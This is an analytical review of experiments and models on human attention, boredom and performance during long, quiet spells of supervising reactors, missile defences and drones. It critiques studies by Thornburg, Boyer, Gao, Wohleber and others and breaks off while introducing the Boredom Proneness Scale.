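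The 27-minute difference in clearance times is unlikely to be due only to people noticing the alarm late. A question appeared in the chat box on the main display every 20 minutes, so anyone who answered on time would have had the alarm panel in front of them. Most of the delay must have come after people noticed the alarm. The simulator's records could help separate these explanations if they show when each person first responded to the alarm and how much they had used the practice loop.

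Thornburg and colleagues also tested whether attention before the alarm predicted performance during it, and found no statistically significant relationship (p = 0.187). The reported statistic has 19 degrees of freedom for error, too few for an analysis of all 36 participants but about right for the 22 who cleared the alarm. If they analysed only those 22, they left out everyone who failed to clear it, the people whose attention matters most. *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading* reaches the opposite conclusion about reactor monitoring, that performance was worse when attention was lower, but bases it on a comparison of a computer model's output with experimental data.

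The experiment supports a cautious version of the usual rule for control rooms. Regulators had long assumed that fewer distractions are better. The FAA introduced its sterile cockpit rule in 1981 after accidents in which distraction played a part, but it covers critical phases of flight such as take-off and landing, when the crew is already busy. It doesn't address whether people should also go without distractions through hours of inactivity. The only direct test of that here compared 18 students who were banned from distractions with 18 who were not.

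### Night shifts in a real control room

Students in a four-hour experiment are also less likely to fall asleep than operators on a night shift. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American reactors and later funded Thornburg's experiment, learned that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant were sleeping on duty. The sleeping was especially common between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. According to *Case Study*, a chapter on reactor operators from the US Office of Technology Assessment, the commission shut the plant a week later, the first time it had ordered a shutdown because of operators' failings.

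For *Field study confirms the belief that keeping busy helps control room operators*, Jensen (2015) sat in the control room of a working plant for nine eight-hour shifts. Every 20 minutes, he asked the reactor operators how busy they had been and how alert they felt compared with the start of the shift, collecting 560 pairs of ratings.

Only 19 of the alertness ratings were low enough to suggest, from what Jensen saw in the room, that an operator was struggling to stay awake. All of them came from the night shift, at three in the morning or later, and 17 followed 20 minutes with little to do. For the second half of the night, Jensen's equation is:

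alertness = 4.033 + 0.368 × workload

Workload runs from 0 (nothing to do) to 12 (overloaded), and an alertness rating of 5 means the operator feels as alert as at the start of the shift. An operator with nothing to do would be expected to rate their alertness at 4.0, and one with a moderate workload of 4 would be expected to rate it at 5.5. During the first half of the day shift, however, busier operators felt slightly less alert (p = 0.008). An hour of inactivity therefore seems much less dangerous at ten in the morning than at five.

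The ratings are self-reported, and Jensen did not assign anyone to be busy or idle. A sleepy operator may do less, or feel less busy, so low alertness could cause low workload as well as result from it. Each operator also gave many ratings, which makes the p-values smaller than they should be. Still, the operators were professionals on real shifts, and the timing of the low ratings matches other research on alertness in the early morning.

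Jensen recommends keeping operators busy with work "or other kinds of stimulating activities". A complete ban on distractions would remove some of those activities at the time of night when operators most need them. Jensen's advice doesn't contradict the reactor experiment, because Jensen did not measure how anyone handled an emergency, and Thornburg and colleagues did not study people struggling to stay awake at five in the morning. A plant might do best to ban phones and give night crews more useful work, such as rehearsing procedures on a practice system, but neither study tested that combination.

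### A hundred seconds to stop the missiles

The second emergency experiment comes from Boyer's 2014 MIT master's thesis, *The impact of rapid transitions in mental workload*, which Cummings supervised. Thirty people each monitored a simulated missile defence system for three hours that were quiet except for two critical events. In each event, missiles approached and every participant had 100 seconds to decide how to allocate the defences.

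Boyer varied whether the events were easy or hard and whether the first one came after 40, 100 or 160 minutes. If he divided the participants equally among the six combinations, each had five people. Throughout the session he measured activity in the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead that researchers associate with planning and reasoning. He used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light into the head to estimate how much oxygenated and deoxygenated blood is present. A brain area that works harder usually receives more oxygenated blood.

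People who had a hard event after 100 minutes of quiet performed worst, and their brain response to the event was smaller than that of people who waited 40 or 160 minutes. Performance therefore did not simply get worse the longer people waited.

In *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task* (2015), Boyer, Cummings and colleagues attribute this to engagement and priming (readiness for an event) being lowest in the middle of the session. This is plausible, since people still remember the instructions well after 40 minutes, and after 160 minutes they may suspect that something has to happen before the end. An operator on an ordinary shift has no such reason to expect an emergency in the last 20 minutes. If this explanation is right, the late group did better partly because they knew they were in an experiment, and a real shift might resemble the middle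 of the session throughout.

Chance could also have produced the pattern. Hard events led to lower scores overall, so one of the three groups with hard events was likely to come last, and if timing made no difference, the middle group would come last about a third of the time. The brain measurements add some support for an effect of timing because they were lowest at the same point, but they come from the same few people.

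The measurements are also difficult to interpret as a sign of mental effort, because the response didn't differ significantly between easy and hard events, although participants' scores did. Boyer and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a system could use these signals to adapt when an operator's attention is poor. To show this, they would need to predict individual failures before an event, in people whose data they had not used to find the pattern.

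### When inattention becomes expensive

Unlike Thornburg and colleagues, Boyer found that people's attention before the event was one of the best predictors of their performance, along with how much they played video games, one personality trait and one of the blood measurements. The time limits could explain the difference. Someone who needs 15 seconds to put down a book and work out what is happening loses 15 percent of the available time in a 100-second emergency, but only about 1 percent in a 20-minute procedure.

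The difficulty of the event also seems to matter. The middle group as a whole showed the smaller brain response, but it performed especially poorly only when the event was hard. An easy event may leave enough time for a slow start. *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading* found that inattention did more damage in difficult tasks, which fits this interpretation. But that finding came from comparing a model with data from a defensive target-tracking experiment, apparently Boyer's, so it may not be independent confirmation.

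In Hart's drone mission, people had plenty of time and an easy job, so distraction did little harm. The reactor alarm was difficult but allowed at least half an hour to respond, while the missile attack allowed less than two minutes. The drone experiments therefore can't justify tolerating distraction in a control room where an operator may have to prevent a collision within seconds.

Neither emergency experiment measured how much the quiet itself impaired performance. The earliest reactor alarm came after 90 minutes and the earliest missile attack after 40 minutes, by which time a typical vigilance decrement is complete. If inactivity had already impaired performance by then, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

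A sudden rise in workload isn't always harmful. *Transitions Between Low and High Levels of Mental Workload* compared gradual and sudden increases with constant workload on a drone command testbed and concluded that such transitions can improve performance on several tasks at once. Some of the failures in the reactor experiment may therefore have had nothing to do with moving from quiet to busy. Inexperienced people with a confusing manual might have failed just as often if the alarm had come in the first five minutes. Thornburg and colleagues could have tested this by adding a group that got the alarm at the start of the session and had the same 30 minutes to clear it as the group that waited three and a half hours.

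## Computer models of attention and performance

Hart needed a series of four-hour sessions to get usable data from 30 people, and a designer who wanted to test a different schedule of prompts would have to run another series. A computer model could run thousands of simulated missions overnight, which would be useful if the simulated operators behaved enough like real ones. Two MIT theses describe attempts to build such a model. The model in Mkrtchyan's 2011 thesis tracks individual tasks as they wait for an operator. The one in Fei Gao's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Modeling human attention and performance in automated environments with low task loading*, tracks how attention rises and falls over the whole session.

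### Tasks waiting for an operator

Mkrtchyan wrote a discrete event simulation, a program that jumps from one event to the next instead of calculating every second in between. Tasks arrive and wait in a queue, and the simulated operator handles them one at a time, but the operator's attention is sometimes elsewhere.

In an invented example, the operator starts reading email at 0:00 and looks back at the mission at 1:20:

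| Task | Arrives | Work starts | Work ends | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to replan | 0:30 | 1:20 | 1:26 | 50 seconds |
| Chat message | 1:10 | 1:26 | 1:46 | 16 seconds |

The prompt waits only because the operator is reading. The message waits ten seconds while the operator reads and another six while the operator deals with the prompt. Over the first two minutes, the operator works for 26 seconds, a utilization of 22 percent. A simulation of this kind draws each job's arrival time and length at random from probability distributions, then repeats the mission many times and averages the results.

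Earlier queueing models of drone operators mostly dealt with busy missions, where tasks wait because the operator is working on something else. In a quiet mission they wait mainly because the operator is distracted. A simple approximation separates the two delays:

average wait = ρs ÷ (1 − ρ) + pm

Here ρ is utilization as a fraction, s is the average time a task takes, p is the share of time the operator is distracted, and m is the average wait for a task that arrives during a distracted spell. The first term is a textbook result for tasks that arrive at random and whose lengths follow an exponential distribution.

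Hart's participants had a utilization of 11.4 percent and took about four seconds per action, so the first term is 0.114 × 4 ÷ 0.886, or about half a second. They were distracted 44 percent of the time. If every distracted spell lasted a minute, a task arriving during one would wait 30 seconds on average, and the second term would be 0.44 × 30, or about 13 seconds. At 70 percent utilization, the first term would rise to more than nine seconds.

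How long tasks wait for a distracted operator depends heavily on how the distracted time is divided up. Suppose an operator has nine distracted spells of one minute and one of 21 minutes. The average spell is three minutes, but a task that arrives while the operator is distracted has a 70 percent chance of landing in the long one, and the average wait for the spell to end is seven and a half minutes. Ten spells of three minutes each would take up the same total time, but the average wait would be a minute and a half. A queueing model therefore needs the lengths of the spells as well as the share of time spent distracted.

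### Good on workload, weaker on performance

Mkrtchyan tested the model on the alert experiment with nine students. He reports that it predicted their workload accurately and their performance "reasonably well".

Workload is the easier of the two to predict. Utilization is the number of tasks multiplied by their average length and divided by the length of the mission, so a model with realistic task numbers and lengths is unlikely to be far off. But it is difficult to predict how many tasks people will create for themselves. In this experiment, self-imposed work raised utilization from the required 2.1 percent to 14.6 percent, so a model that left it out would have underestimated utilization by a factor of about seven.

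With only nine participants, the test also wasn't very strict. If their utilization varied as much as that of Hart's participants, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average would run from about 12 to 17 percent, and the experiment couldn't have distinguished between models whose predictions fell in that range.

The model did less well on performance because it had no way to represent operator error. Its operators could be late, but they always did each task correctly. A real operator might label a hostile target as friendly. In a queue, that task is complete as soon as the operator closes the window, but in the mission the helicopter may never attack the target.

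Mistakes like this affect the score far more than short delays do. The alert experiment had three hostile targets. If operators had a 10 percent chance of making a fatal mistake with each one, 27 percent of them would lose at least one target. A model that leaves out such mistakes would predict that none of them would.

Most of Mkrtchyan's participants scored very high, which probably helped the model, because they can't have made many serious errors for it to miss. It would probably have done worse with Hart's participants, five of whom destroyed nothing. Mkrtchyan recommends adding errors to the model, but that would require knowing how often people make each kind of mistake and whether they make more of them when bored, and a few hostile targets per session provide very little data on either.

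### The Boredom Influence Diagram

Gao wanted to explain why an operator's attention changes during a quiet session. This is a broader question than how long tasks wait, which a queueing model can address by taking the operator's periods of distraction as given.

The starting point was the Boredom Influence Diagram, which Cummings, Gao and Thornburg introduced in *Boredom in the Workplace*. They reviewed research on boredom and related fields and brought together the influences on boredom and its effects. They describe boredom as closely related to vigilance, attention management and task performance, so a remedy aimed at one of these may affect the others.

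A diagram of influences can show that one thing affects another, but not by how much or how quickly. The size and speed of an effect matter when two influences work against each other. For example, low task load may let an operator's attention drift, but it also gives the operator time to create extra work, which may keep attention on the mission. Without numbers, the diagram can't be used to predict which effect will be larger after three hours.

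In their review, Cummings, Gao and Thornburg call it critical to develop continuous measures of boredom from physiological signals. A model can calculate an operator's boredom for every minute of a mission, but without such measures researchers cannot check most of those values against data.

### Gao's feedback loops

Gao turned the diagram into a system dynamics model and called it the Performance and Attention with Low-task-loading (PAL) model. System dynamics models track quantities that build up or drain away, in which each quantity can affect how fast the others change.

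Low task load gradually reduces an operator's capacity to stay on task, and as that capacity falls, the operator's attention drifts away from the mission.

An attentive operator has more attention than the required tasks need and uses some of it for self-imposed work, such as extra replans and searches. This work raises the load and slows the loss of attention. But if attention falls far enough, the operator stops creating extra work. The load then drops further and attention falls faster, so the decline may keep accelerating.

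Stress has the opposite effect, raising attention when an operator feels that the mission needs more than it is getting. This keeps attention from falling to zero, and an alarm can restore it quickly.

A much simpler equation than Gao's can show how a drain and a pull produce a curve like the one in Hart's data:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ − kAₙ + b

Aₙ is the percentage of hour n that the operator spends in directed attention, k is the fraction of attention that drains away between one hour and the next, and b is the number of percentage points that stress restores. Hart's participants averaged about 46 percent in the first hour. With k = 0.6 and b = 15.6, the second hour comes to 46 − 27.6 + 15.6 = 34 percent:

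| Hour | Simple equation | Hart's participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 percent | 46 percent |
| 2 | 34 percent | 34 percent |
| 3 | 29 percent | 27 percent |
| 4 | 27 percent | 29 percent |

Attention settles where the drain equals the pull, at b ÷ k, or 26 percent. The model matches the four measurements closely because the starting level, k and b were all chosen to make it match. Three adjustable numbers can fit four measurements this well even if stress had no effect. Attention would follow much the same curve in a person who learned in the first hour that the mission needed little watching.

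The PAL model has more variables and loops, so it can represent more of what operators do, but it also has more parameters to adjust. Whether it has captured the causes of inattention depends on how well it predicts the behavior of people whose data Gao didn't use to set those parameters.

### A good fit to Hart's experiment

Gao measured the agreement between the model and the experiments with R², which compares the model's errors with those of a very crude alternative:

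R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ÷ Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the measured value at time i, ŷᵢ is the model's value at that time, and ȳ is the average of all the measured values. The sign Σ means the sum over all times. R² compares the model with a flat line at ȳ, which matches the average but ignores every change. A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model no better than the flat line has an R² of 0.

For Hart's experiment, R² was 0.627 for attention and 0.983 for the number of targets found. The model's squared error for attention was therefore about 63 percent lower than the flat line's. This is a reasonable result for something as variable as attention, and it shows that the model can reproduce a decline like the one in Hart's recordings.

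The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the number of targets found is a running total. It starts at zero and can only rise, so almost any model in which operators keep finding targets will have a high R². Suppose, using invented figures, that a group has found an average of 0.9 targets per person after one hour, 1.7 after two, 2.6 after three and 3.3 after four. A straight line that starts at zero and adds 0.8 targets an hour has an R² of 0.98, even though it doesn't model attention or boredom.

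The same line fits poorly when the targets are counted separately for each hour. The group found 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 in successive hours, but the line predicts 0.8 for each, so R² falls to −0.09. The poor fit is hard to see in the running total because most of each value is carried over from the hour before.

Hart's simulator also released one target at the start of each hour, so the experiment itself spread the finds across the session. Predicting how long each target stayed hidden after its release would be a better test of the PAL model.

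### The failure in the alert experiment

The experiment by Mkrtchyan and colleagues was a harder test of the model, with new people on the same simulator. The model's R² for attention was −0.517 in the sessions with alerts and −1.021 in the sessions without them.

R² can be negative because a model may predict new data less accurately than the flat line does. At −0.517, the model's squared errors were about one and a half times those of the flat line, and at −1.021 they were about twice as large. The average level of attention in each condition would have given a more accurate picture of the session than the model did. The comparison is slightly unfair, since nobody knows the average until the experiment is over, but a useful model of how attention changes should still predict better than the flat line.

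The chimes can't be the main reason for the failure, because the model did worse in the sessions without them. Those sessions were closer to the conditions of Hart's experiment and should have been easier to predict.

R² also depends on how much attention changed. If attention stays nearly level, a flat line at the average fits almost perfectly, and even a small error gives a model a negative R². Hart's hourly averages typically lay about 7 points from their overall average. If attention in the alert experiment varied by the same amount, the two R² values would correspond to typical errors of about 9 and 10 points. Such errors would matter, but they are much smaller than the 30-point difference in directed attention between the two experiments. It therefore seems likely that the model's curve was already well above Hart's but still had the wrong level or shape for the new group.

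With the numbers that match Hart's participants, attention in the simple equation settles at 26 percent. Keeping it at 64 percent, the average in the alert experiment, would require raising b from 15.6 to 38.4 with the same drain. The pull back to the mission would then be about two and a half times as strong in one group of young volunteers as in another. Differences in pay and video coding might account for part of this, but someone running the model before the experiment would have had no obvious way to choose the right value.

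A model can correctly predict that attention falls under low task load, which was Gao's first hypothesis, even if it gets the level of attention wrong. The students' directed attention fell between their two sessions, but several of them attributed this to knowing the interface better. A single-session model that leaves out learning would have to treat each person as new to the interface on the second day.

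### Explaining failures in an emergency

Gao next compared the model with the reactor and missile experiments to see whether it could connect attention during the quiet hours with performance in an emergency. The reactor comparison supported the hypothesis that people perform worse when their attention is lower, and the missile comparison supported the hypothesis that inattention does more harm when the task is difficult.

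The evidence for the first of these is weak, because the model's results could match the experiment's for the wrong reason. The model predicts that people with later alarms will do worse, because attention falls over time and lower attention worsens performance. In the experiment they did do worse, but they also had much less time to clear the alarm before the session ended. In a model that ignored the deadline, its effect would be counted as an effect of inattention. Thornburg and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's attention before the alarm and their performance. The ban on distractions also had no significant effect on directed attention, so a model based on attention could not easily explain any benefit from the ban.

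Even predicting held-out data (data not used to fit the model) might not prove much in the reactor experiment. Eleven of the 12 people with the earliest alarm cleared it, and four of the 12 with the latest alarm did. A straight line between those two results predicts 7.5 successes for the middle group, which actually had seven. A model would have to predict better than the line before there was evidence that its feedback loops add anything, and with 12 people per group there is almost no room for it to do so.

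The missile experiment is a harder test for a model because the middle group did worst when the event was difficult. A straight line between the early and late groups would miss this, and so would any model in which attention only declines. A model in which stress or expectation has a strong enough effect could produce a dip followed by a recovery. But if a researcher adjusted the strength of that effect after seeing the dip, the match would show only that the model is flexible. The dip may also be due to chance, in which case a model that reproduced it would be fitting noise.

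Gao concludes that PAL is "a generalized theory" that could explain behaviour under low task load in different kinds of supervisory control. The model offers one consistent account of three rather different tasks. But explaining results after the fact is easier than predicting them, and the model's predictions for the new group of drone operators were less accurate than a flat line.

### Groups and individuals

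The models are better suited to groups than to individuals, since averaging removes most of the differences between people. In Hart's experiment, the share of time operators spent distracted had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A model that predicted the group's average of 44 percent exactly would still be wrong by more than 20 points for roughly one operator in three.

Predicting an individual's score is even harder. Suppose an operator has a 60 percent chance of destroying each of two hostile targets. Even a perfect model could do no better than predict that one target will be destroyed, which would be right only 48 percent of the time. Modeling attention in more detail would not help, because with so few targets the score depends heavily on luck.

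Researchers could fit a model to data from each person's first hour and use it to predict the other three. The model would have to predict better than a simple rule, such as the person's first-hour attention minus the group's average decline. Gao recommends further research on individual differences, partly to help choose people for these jobs, but employers shouldn't use a model to decide who gets hired if it can't yet beat such a rule.

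A new group's average is also hard to predict because groups can differ by much more than sampling error. With 30 people, the sampling error in average directed attention is only about 3 percentage points, yet the averages in the two drone experiments differed by 30 points. Testing more people in one laboratory would do little to account for differences caused by pay, familiarity or the kind of person who volunteers. To predict the average for the intended operators, a designer would first have to observe some of them doing the job.

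After that, a model could help compare designs for the same operators. The queueing approach can estimate how much longer a message would wait if operators looked back every five minutes instead of every two, and whether that delay would matter in a slow mission. Models with feedback loops are more useful when a design might change people's behaviour. With a model that includes self-imposed work, Hart could have seen, before she recruited anyone, that her three replanning intervals might all produce much the same workload.

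## A two-hour surveillance task with unreliable automation

Hart's participants had four targets to find in four hours, too few to show whether their performance declined during the session. In 2019, Ryan Wohleber, Gerald Matthews and colleagues at the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory published a study with a mission busy enough to measure such a decline. In a two-hour simulation, 131 people each supervised four drones and made about one scored surveillance decision a minute. The researchers also varied how often the drones' automation gave bad advice.

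### One image, twenty seconds

The participants were psychology undergraduates, 50 women and 81 men with an average age of 20, who took part for class credit. After about an hour of training, they watched four drones follow routes that the automation had chosen. Whenever a drone passed a target, it collected an image, and a new row appeared in one of two queues.

The easier images showed 19 to 26 green shapes on a map, including one to eight diamonds. Participants had to count the diamonds and ignore the squares, circles and triangles. The automation highlighted one of eight possible answers, and participants had 30 seconds to confirm it or click another.

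The harder images showed two to seven tanks. Friendly and enemy tanks differed slightly in dimensions and gun barrel length. The automation drew red boxes around the tanks it classified as enemies, and participants had 20 seconds to check the classifications and decide whether to authorize a strike.

In an invented example, a row appears in the tank queue while the operator is reading a chat message. The operator clicks the row six seconds later and sees five tanks, three of them boxed. The automation recommends authorizing the strike. Two boxed tanks are clearly enemies, but the third has the friendly barrel length, so the operator clicks the option not to authorize. If the operator had finished reading the message first, the image might have expired before being opened.

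Over the two hours, each participant received 60 images of each kind. Participants also had to click each of 48 unidentified aircraft within ten seconds and respond to warning lights, number puzzles, radio calls and chat questions. A task arrived about every 30 seconds.

In both surveillance tasks, the automation was right about 86.7 percent of the time (52 of 60 images) for 67 participants and 60 percent of the time (36 of 60) for the other 64. Wohleber and colleagues chose these levels because an earlier review of 20 studies had found that automation less than about 70 percent reliable was worse than none. A participant who confirmed every recommendation without looking would have scored the same percentage as the automation.

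The researchers calculated three measures for each 15-minute period: accuracy (the percentage of correct decisions), dependence (how often participants confirmed the automation's choice) and neglect (the percentage of images that expired unopened).

### Which task got worse

The table shows how accuracy changed from the first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean participants were less accurate than at the start.

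| Minutes | Diamonds, reliable automation | Diamonds, unreliable automation | Tanks, reliable automation | Tanks, unreliable automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.49 | −0.95 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | 0.37 | −0.28 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.81 | −1.05 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| 60–75 | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 75–90 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
| 90–105 | 0.18 | −0.39 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
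| 105–120 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Accuracy in the tank task fell in the second hour, averaging about 0.4 standard deviations below the starting level with reliable automation and 0.8 below with unreliable automation. The two groups' trends differed significantly (p < 0.001). Accuracy in the diamond task fluctuated in the first hour but was close to its starting level in the second. Neglect rose after 45 minutes in both tasks, by similar amounts in the two groups.

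In the tank task, accuracy with unreliable automation began to decline later than in a typical vigilance decrement. It held up for 45 minutes, fell for the next hour, and then recovered in the last 15 minutes. Wohleber and colleagues attribute the recovery to an "end effect", in which participants may have made a final effort because they could see on the map that the drones were nearing the ends of their routes.

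Differences in image difficulty probably caused some of these ups and downs. In the diamond task, both groups did much worse at 15–30 and 45–60 minutes and better in between, and the correlation between the two groups' results is 0.92. Fatigue is unlikely to rise and fall at the same times in two separate groups, but a batch of hard images would affect both.

Each 15-minute interval had only seven to nine images of each kind, so one extra mistake lowered a person's accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points. If everyone in a group saw the images in the same order, testing more people wouldn't solve this, because they would all see the hard images in the same interval. The largest fall in the table, 1.99 standard deviations, could partly reflect a few difficult tanks or an unusual number of wrong recommendations. Wohleber and colleagues acknowledge that the automation's reliability varied somewhat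 between intervals. Shuffling the images for each participant would have separated the effect of time from the effect of the images.

The tank result is still reasonably good evidence of a decline, because accuracy was below its starting level in both groups for three intervals in a row. The exact size and start time of the decline are much less certain.

### Why people stopped taking the automation's advice

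In the tank task, participants in both groups depended on the automation less as the two hours went on, and the drop was larger when the automation was unreliable. They tended to confirm its choices too often at first and not often enough by the end. The researchers had expected tired participants to depend on it more, since confirming its choice takes less effort than checking it. The trend in the diamond task was harder to interpret.

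Dependence is an awkward measure, because it counts agreement with the automation and not use of its advice. Suppose a participant ignores the recommendation in the tank task and judges every image independently. If the automation is right with probability r and the participant with probability q, they will agree this often:

agreement = rq + (1 − r)(1 − q)

The first term covers the images that the participant and the automation both get right. The second covers those that both get wrong, where their answers always match because there are only two options. If the participant's own accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent, agreement with the reliable automation falls from 79 to 65 percent, even though the participant never used its advice. Agreement with the unreliable automation falls only from 58 to 54 percent.

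A loss of accuracy alone should therefore have lowered dependence more in the group with reliable automation. Dependence actually fell more steeply in the other group, so those participants probably changed how they treated the advice, perhaps because they noticed how often it was wrong. But the group with reliable automation also confirmed fewer of the automation's choices over time, even though accepting nearly all of them would have been an easy way to score well. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that tired participants stopped judging the automation's advice because it felt like one more task.

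### What this design can and cannot measure

Wohleber's participants made up to 120 scored surveillance decisions each, or nearly 16,000 in total, whereas Hart's 30 participants had 60 hostile targets in total. Because the same kind of image kept arriving, the researchers could compare each person's accuracy in the second hour with their accuracy at the start. With more than 60 people in each group, they had a good chance of detecting a change of about a third of a standard deviation, far smaller than the alert experiment with nine students could detect.

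Counting neglected images separately also helps to distinguish looking away from misjudging, which a detection score alone can't do. Participants made more mistakes about tanks they had chosen to inspect, so looking away can't explain the whole decline.

The same steady flow of work left people little free time. Anyone who spent five minutes on a phone call would have let about five surveillance images expire, along with several other tasks. This mission had no long gaps, so unlike Hart's, it can't show how people use them.

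Wohleber's mission is an unusual vigilance task. According to Grier (2003), only 2 to 5 percent of the events in a typical laboratory vigilance test are signals that need a response. In Wohleber's mission, every surveillance image needed a decision, and operators knew when to make one because the image appeared in a queue. The experiment measured how well people judged images late in a session, but not whether they would have noticed something that didn't appear in the queue.

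### Worn out or fed up?

The late decline in the tank task bears on a long dispute about why people get worse at monitoring. Psychologists once thought monitoring was easy work that left people under-stimulated and drowsy. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, argue that it is demanding. In their resource theory, sustained attention uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than people can restore it while they keep watching.

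Their best argument comes from a meta-analysis, cited by Wohleber and colleagues, which found that people's ability to tell signals from other events declined more on harder tasks. If boredom were the main cause of the decline, a more demanding task ought to hold people's attention better. Measurements of blood flow in the brain during long watches also support the theory.

Hancock's *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) compares the vigilance decrement to an iatrogenic illness, one caused by a doctor's treatment. Experimenters make people watch a dull display that they didn't choose and can't leave. People respond by making less effort, which Hancock considers a reasonable adaptation to bad conditions, not a loss of capacity. He holds designers responsible for the decline because they created a job that requires such watching.

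An earlier drone experiment, in which Warm himself took part, provides some of the best evidence for this view. Wohleber and colleagues report that the vigilance decrement disappeared when participants could use the mouse to destroy threats they detected. Destroying threats was extra work, so a simple depletion theory would predict a larger decline. Having some control over the outcome seems to have kept people engaged. Resource theorists could reply that alternating between watching and acting gives each mental resource time to recover.

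Some of the decline in detection may also come from better knowledge of the task rather than boredom. *The vigilance decrement* describes an analysis of 30 published studies which found that observers tend to expect too many signals at first. As they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer, and so detect fewer of the real ones.

The same review also includes a result that is harder to reconcile with Hancock's argument. In a comparison of humans and jumping spiders over three periods of about four minutes, the humans' detection rate fell from about 80 to 70 percent and the spiders' from 57 to 40 percent. The spiders were also watching an experimenter's display, but it would be odd to attribute their decline to a loss of personal control.

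The evidence that monitoring is stressful, which Warm and colleagues emphasize, doesn't settle the dispute. Hancock also expects monitoring to be stressful, because someone else is forcing the observer to keep watching.

### How the drone results fit

Accuracy declined more in the harder task, and even more with unreliable automation, as resource theory predicted. Participants also rated their workload higher with unreliable automation (40 out of 100) than with reliable automation (32 out of 100, p = 0.013). But Hancock's account can also explain these results, because a person who puts in less effort will probably miss small differences in barrel length first.

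Other results fit resource theory less well. Both workload ratings were below the midpoint of the scale and distress didn't rise, but participants' engagement with the task fell by 1.3 standard deviations. Accuracy also recovered in the final 15 minutes without a rest. If participants could do better once the end was near, they probably hadn't been making their full effort before then.

Wohleber and colleagues suggest that even light work may slowly drain resources, and that extra motivation made up for the shortage at the end. This is possible, but a theory that explains every decline by resources and every recovery by motivation is hard to refute. The recovery also needs confirmation, since the last images may just have been easier. An experimenter could shuffle the images and hide the drones' progress from half the participants. If only those who knew the end was near improved, effort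 would be the better explanation.

*Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) reports a US Army experiment that varied the amount of work directly. Twenty-two soldiers watched a map for threats and changed symbols, for two hours at four events a minute and two hours at 19. In the first session, accuracy at the slow rate fell from about 92 percent to 88 and then to roughly 80 within 45 minutes, while at the fast rate it stayed near 91 percent. If depleted mental resources had caused the decline, accuracy should have fallen more at the fast rate.

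The comparison between the slow and fast rates is weak. The analysis that included both rates was not significant, and the decline at the slow rate only just reached the threshold for significance (p = 0.05). When the soldiers returned for a second session, accuracy declined at the fast rate too (p = 0.047). The task also used a single map, and the soldiers did not direct a team of drones.

Matthews, Wohleber and others had also run a much busier version of the four-drone simulation (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2020). Overload tended to make people less accurate in the surveillance tasks, more likely to neglect images and less willing to use the automation. The quiet version produced similar problems in its second hour, so a supervisor can't tell from neglected images and unused automation alone whether an operator has too much to do or too little.

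Overall, the drone results slightly favour reduced effort over depletion, but there may be no single cause. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people track a target in a driving simulator while responding to signals. The results supported a combination of overload, underload and a third explanation, in which people move their attention to whatever seems most worthwhile. The dual task lasted only about 12 minutes, so it can't show which of these matters most in the second hour of a mission.

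### Longer sessions and more recent experiments

An experiment by Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) came closer to the length of Wohleber's, though with only one aircraft. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, they had 12 people supervise a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, with a short break in the middle. Participants watched the altitude, speed, heading and flap position for significant changes and judged whether the autopilot had followed a rule. The changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart, and people reacted more slowly after longer waits.

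Short and long waits occurred throughout the session, so the researchers could separate the effect of waiting from the effect of time on the task. They also made long waits rarer, keeping the chance of a change roughly constant from moment to moment so that participants couldn't easily predict the next change. The result suggests that people start to disengage within a minute or two of inactivity, even without a phone call or book to distract them. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, because the study had only 12 participants.

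Recent multi-drone studies have often used shorter or busier tasks. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), participants watched seven-second clips of a swarm and reported the colour of a drone that had vanished. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) divided four search-and-rescue scenarios between two sessions to limit fatigue. This is sensible for testing software but removes much of what vigilance researchers want to study. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025) describes certified pilots who each supervised four simulated firefighting aircraft. They coped well until avoiding other aircraft gave them too much work, especially when two entered the airspace at once.

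Field exercises have lasted longer. ZME Science reports that trained commanders worked shifts of one and a half to three hours with robot swarms, the largest of which included 110 drones and 30 ground vehicles. According to Oregon State University, the commanders rated their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. But these shifts were busy, because the commanders were assigning tasks and responding to thousands of simulated hazards.

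Researchers could combine the strengths of the Florida and MIT designs by sending each operator one scored image every ten minutes for four hours and letting them read or talk in between. Each person would make 24 decisions, and a group of 131 would make more than 3,000, which would be enough to measure a decline in accuracy across the group. A camera would record what people did between images.

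## Boredom proneness and personality as predictors

Several of the experiments included questionnaires about boredom or personality, which a job applicant could fill in within minutes. The results give employers little reason to use these questionnaires to predict which applicants would cope well with hours of quiet while supervising drones.

### The Boredom Proneness Scale

Richard Farmer and Norman Sundberg published the Boredom Proneness Scale in 1986. It has 28 statements, and in the original version people mark each one true or false. Each answer that suggests a tendency to boredom adds a point, so scores run from 0 to 28. For ten of the statements, "false" is the answer that adds the point. Some examples, in paraphrase:

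| Statement | Answer that adds a point |
|---|---|
| Time usually drags for me | True |
| Standing in a queue makes me restless | True |
| I often have hours to fill and nothing to fill them with | True |
| I can keep myself amused without much trouble | False |
| Waiting doesn't bother me | False |
| I concentrate easily on what I'm doing | False |

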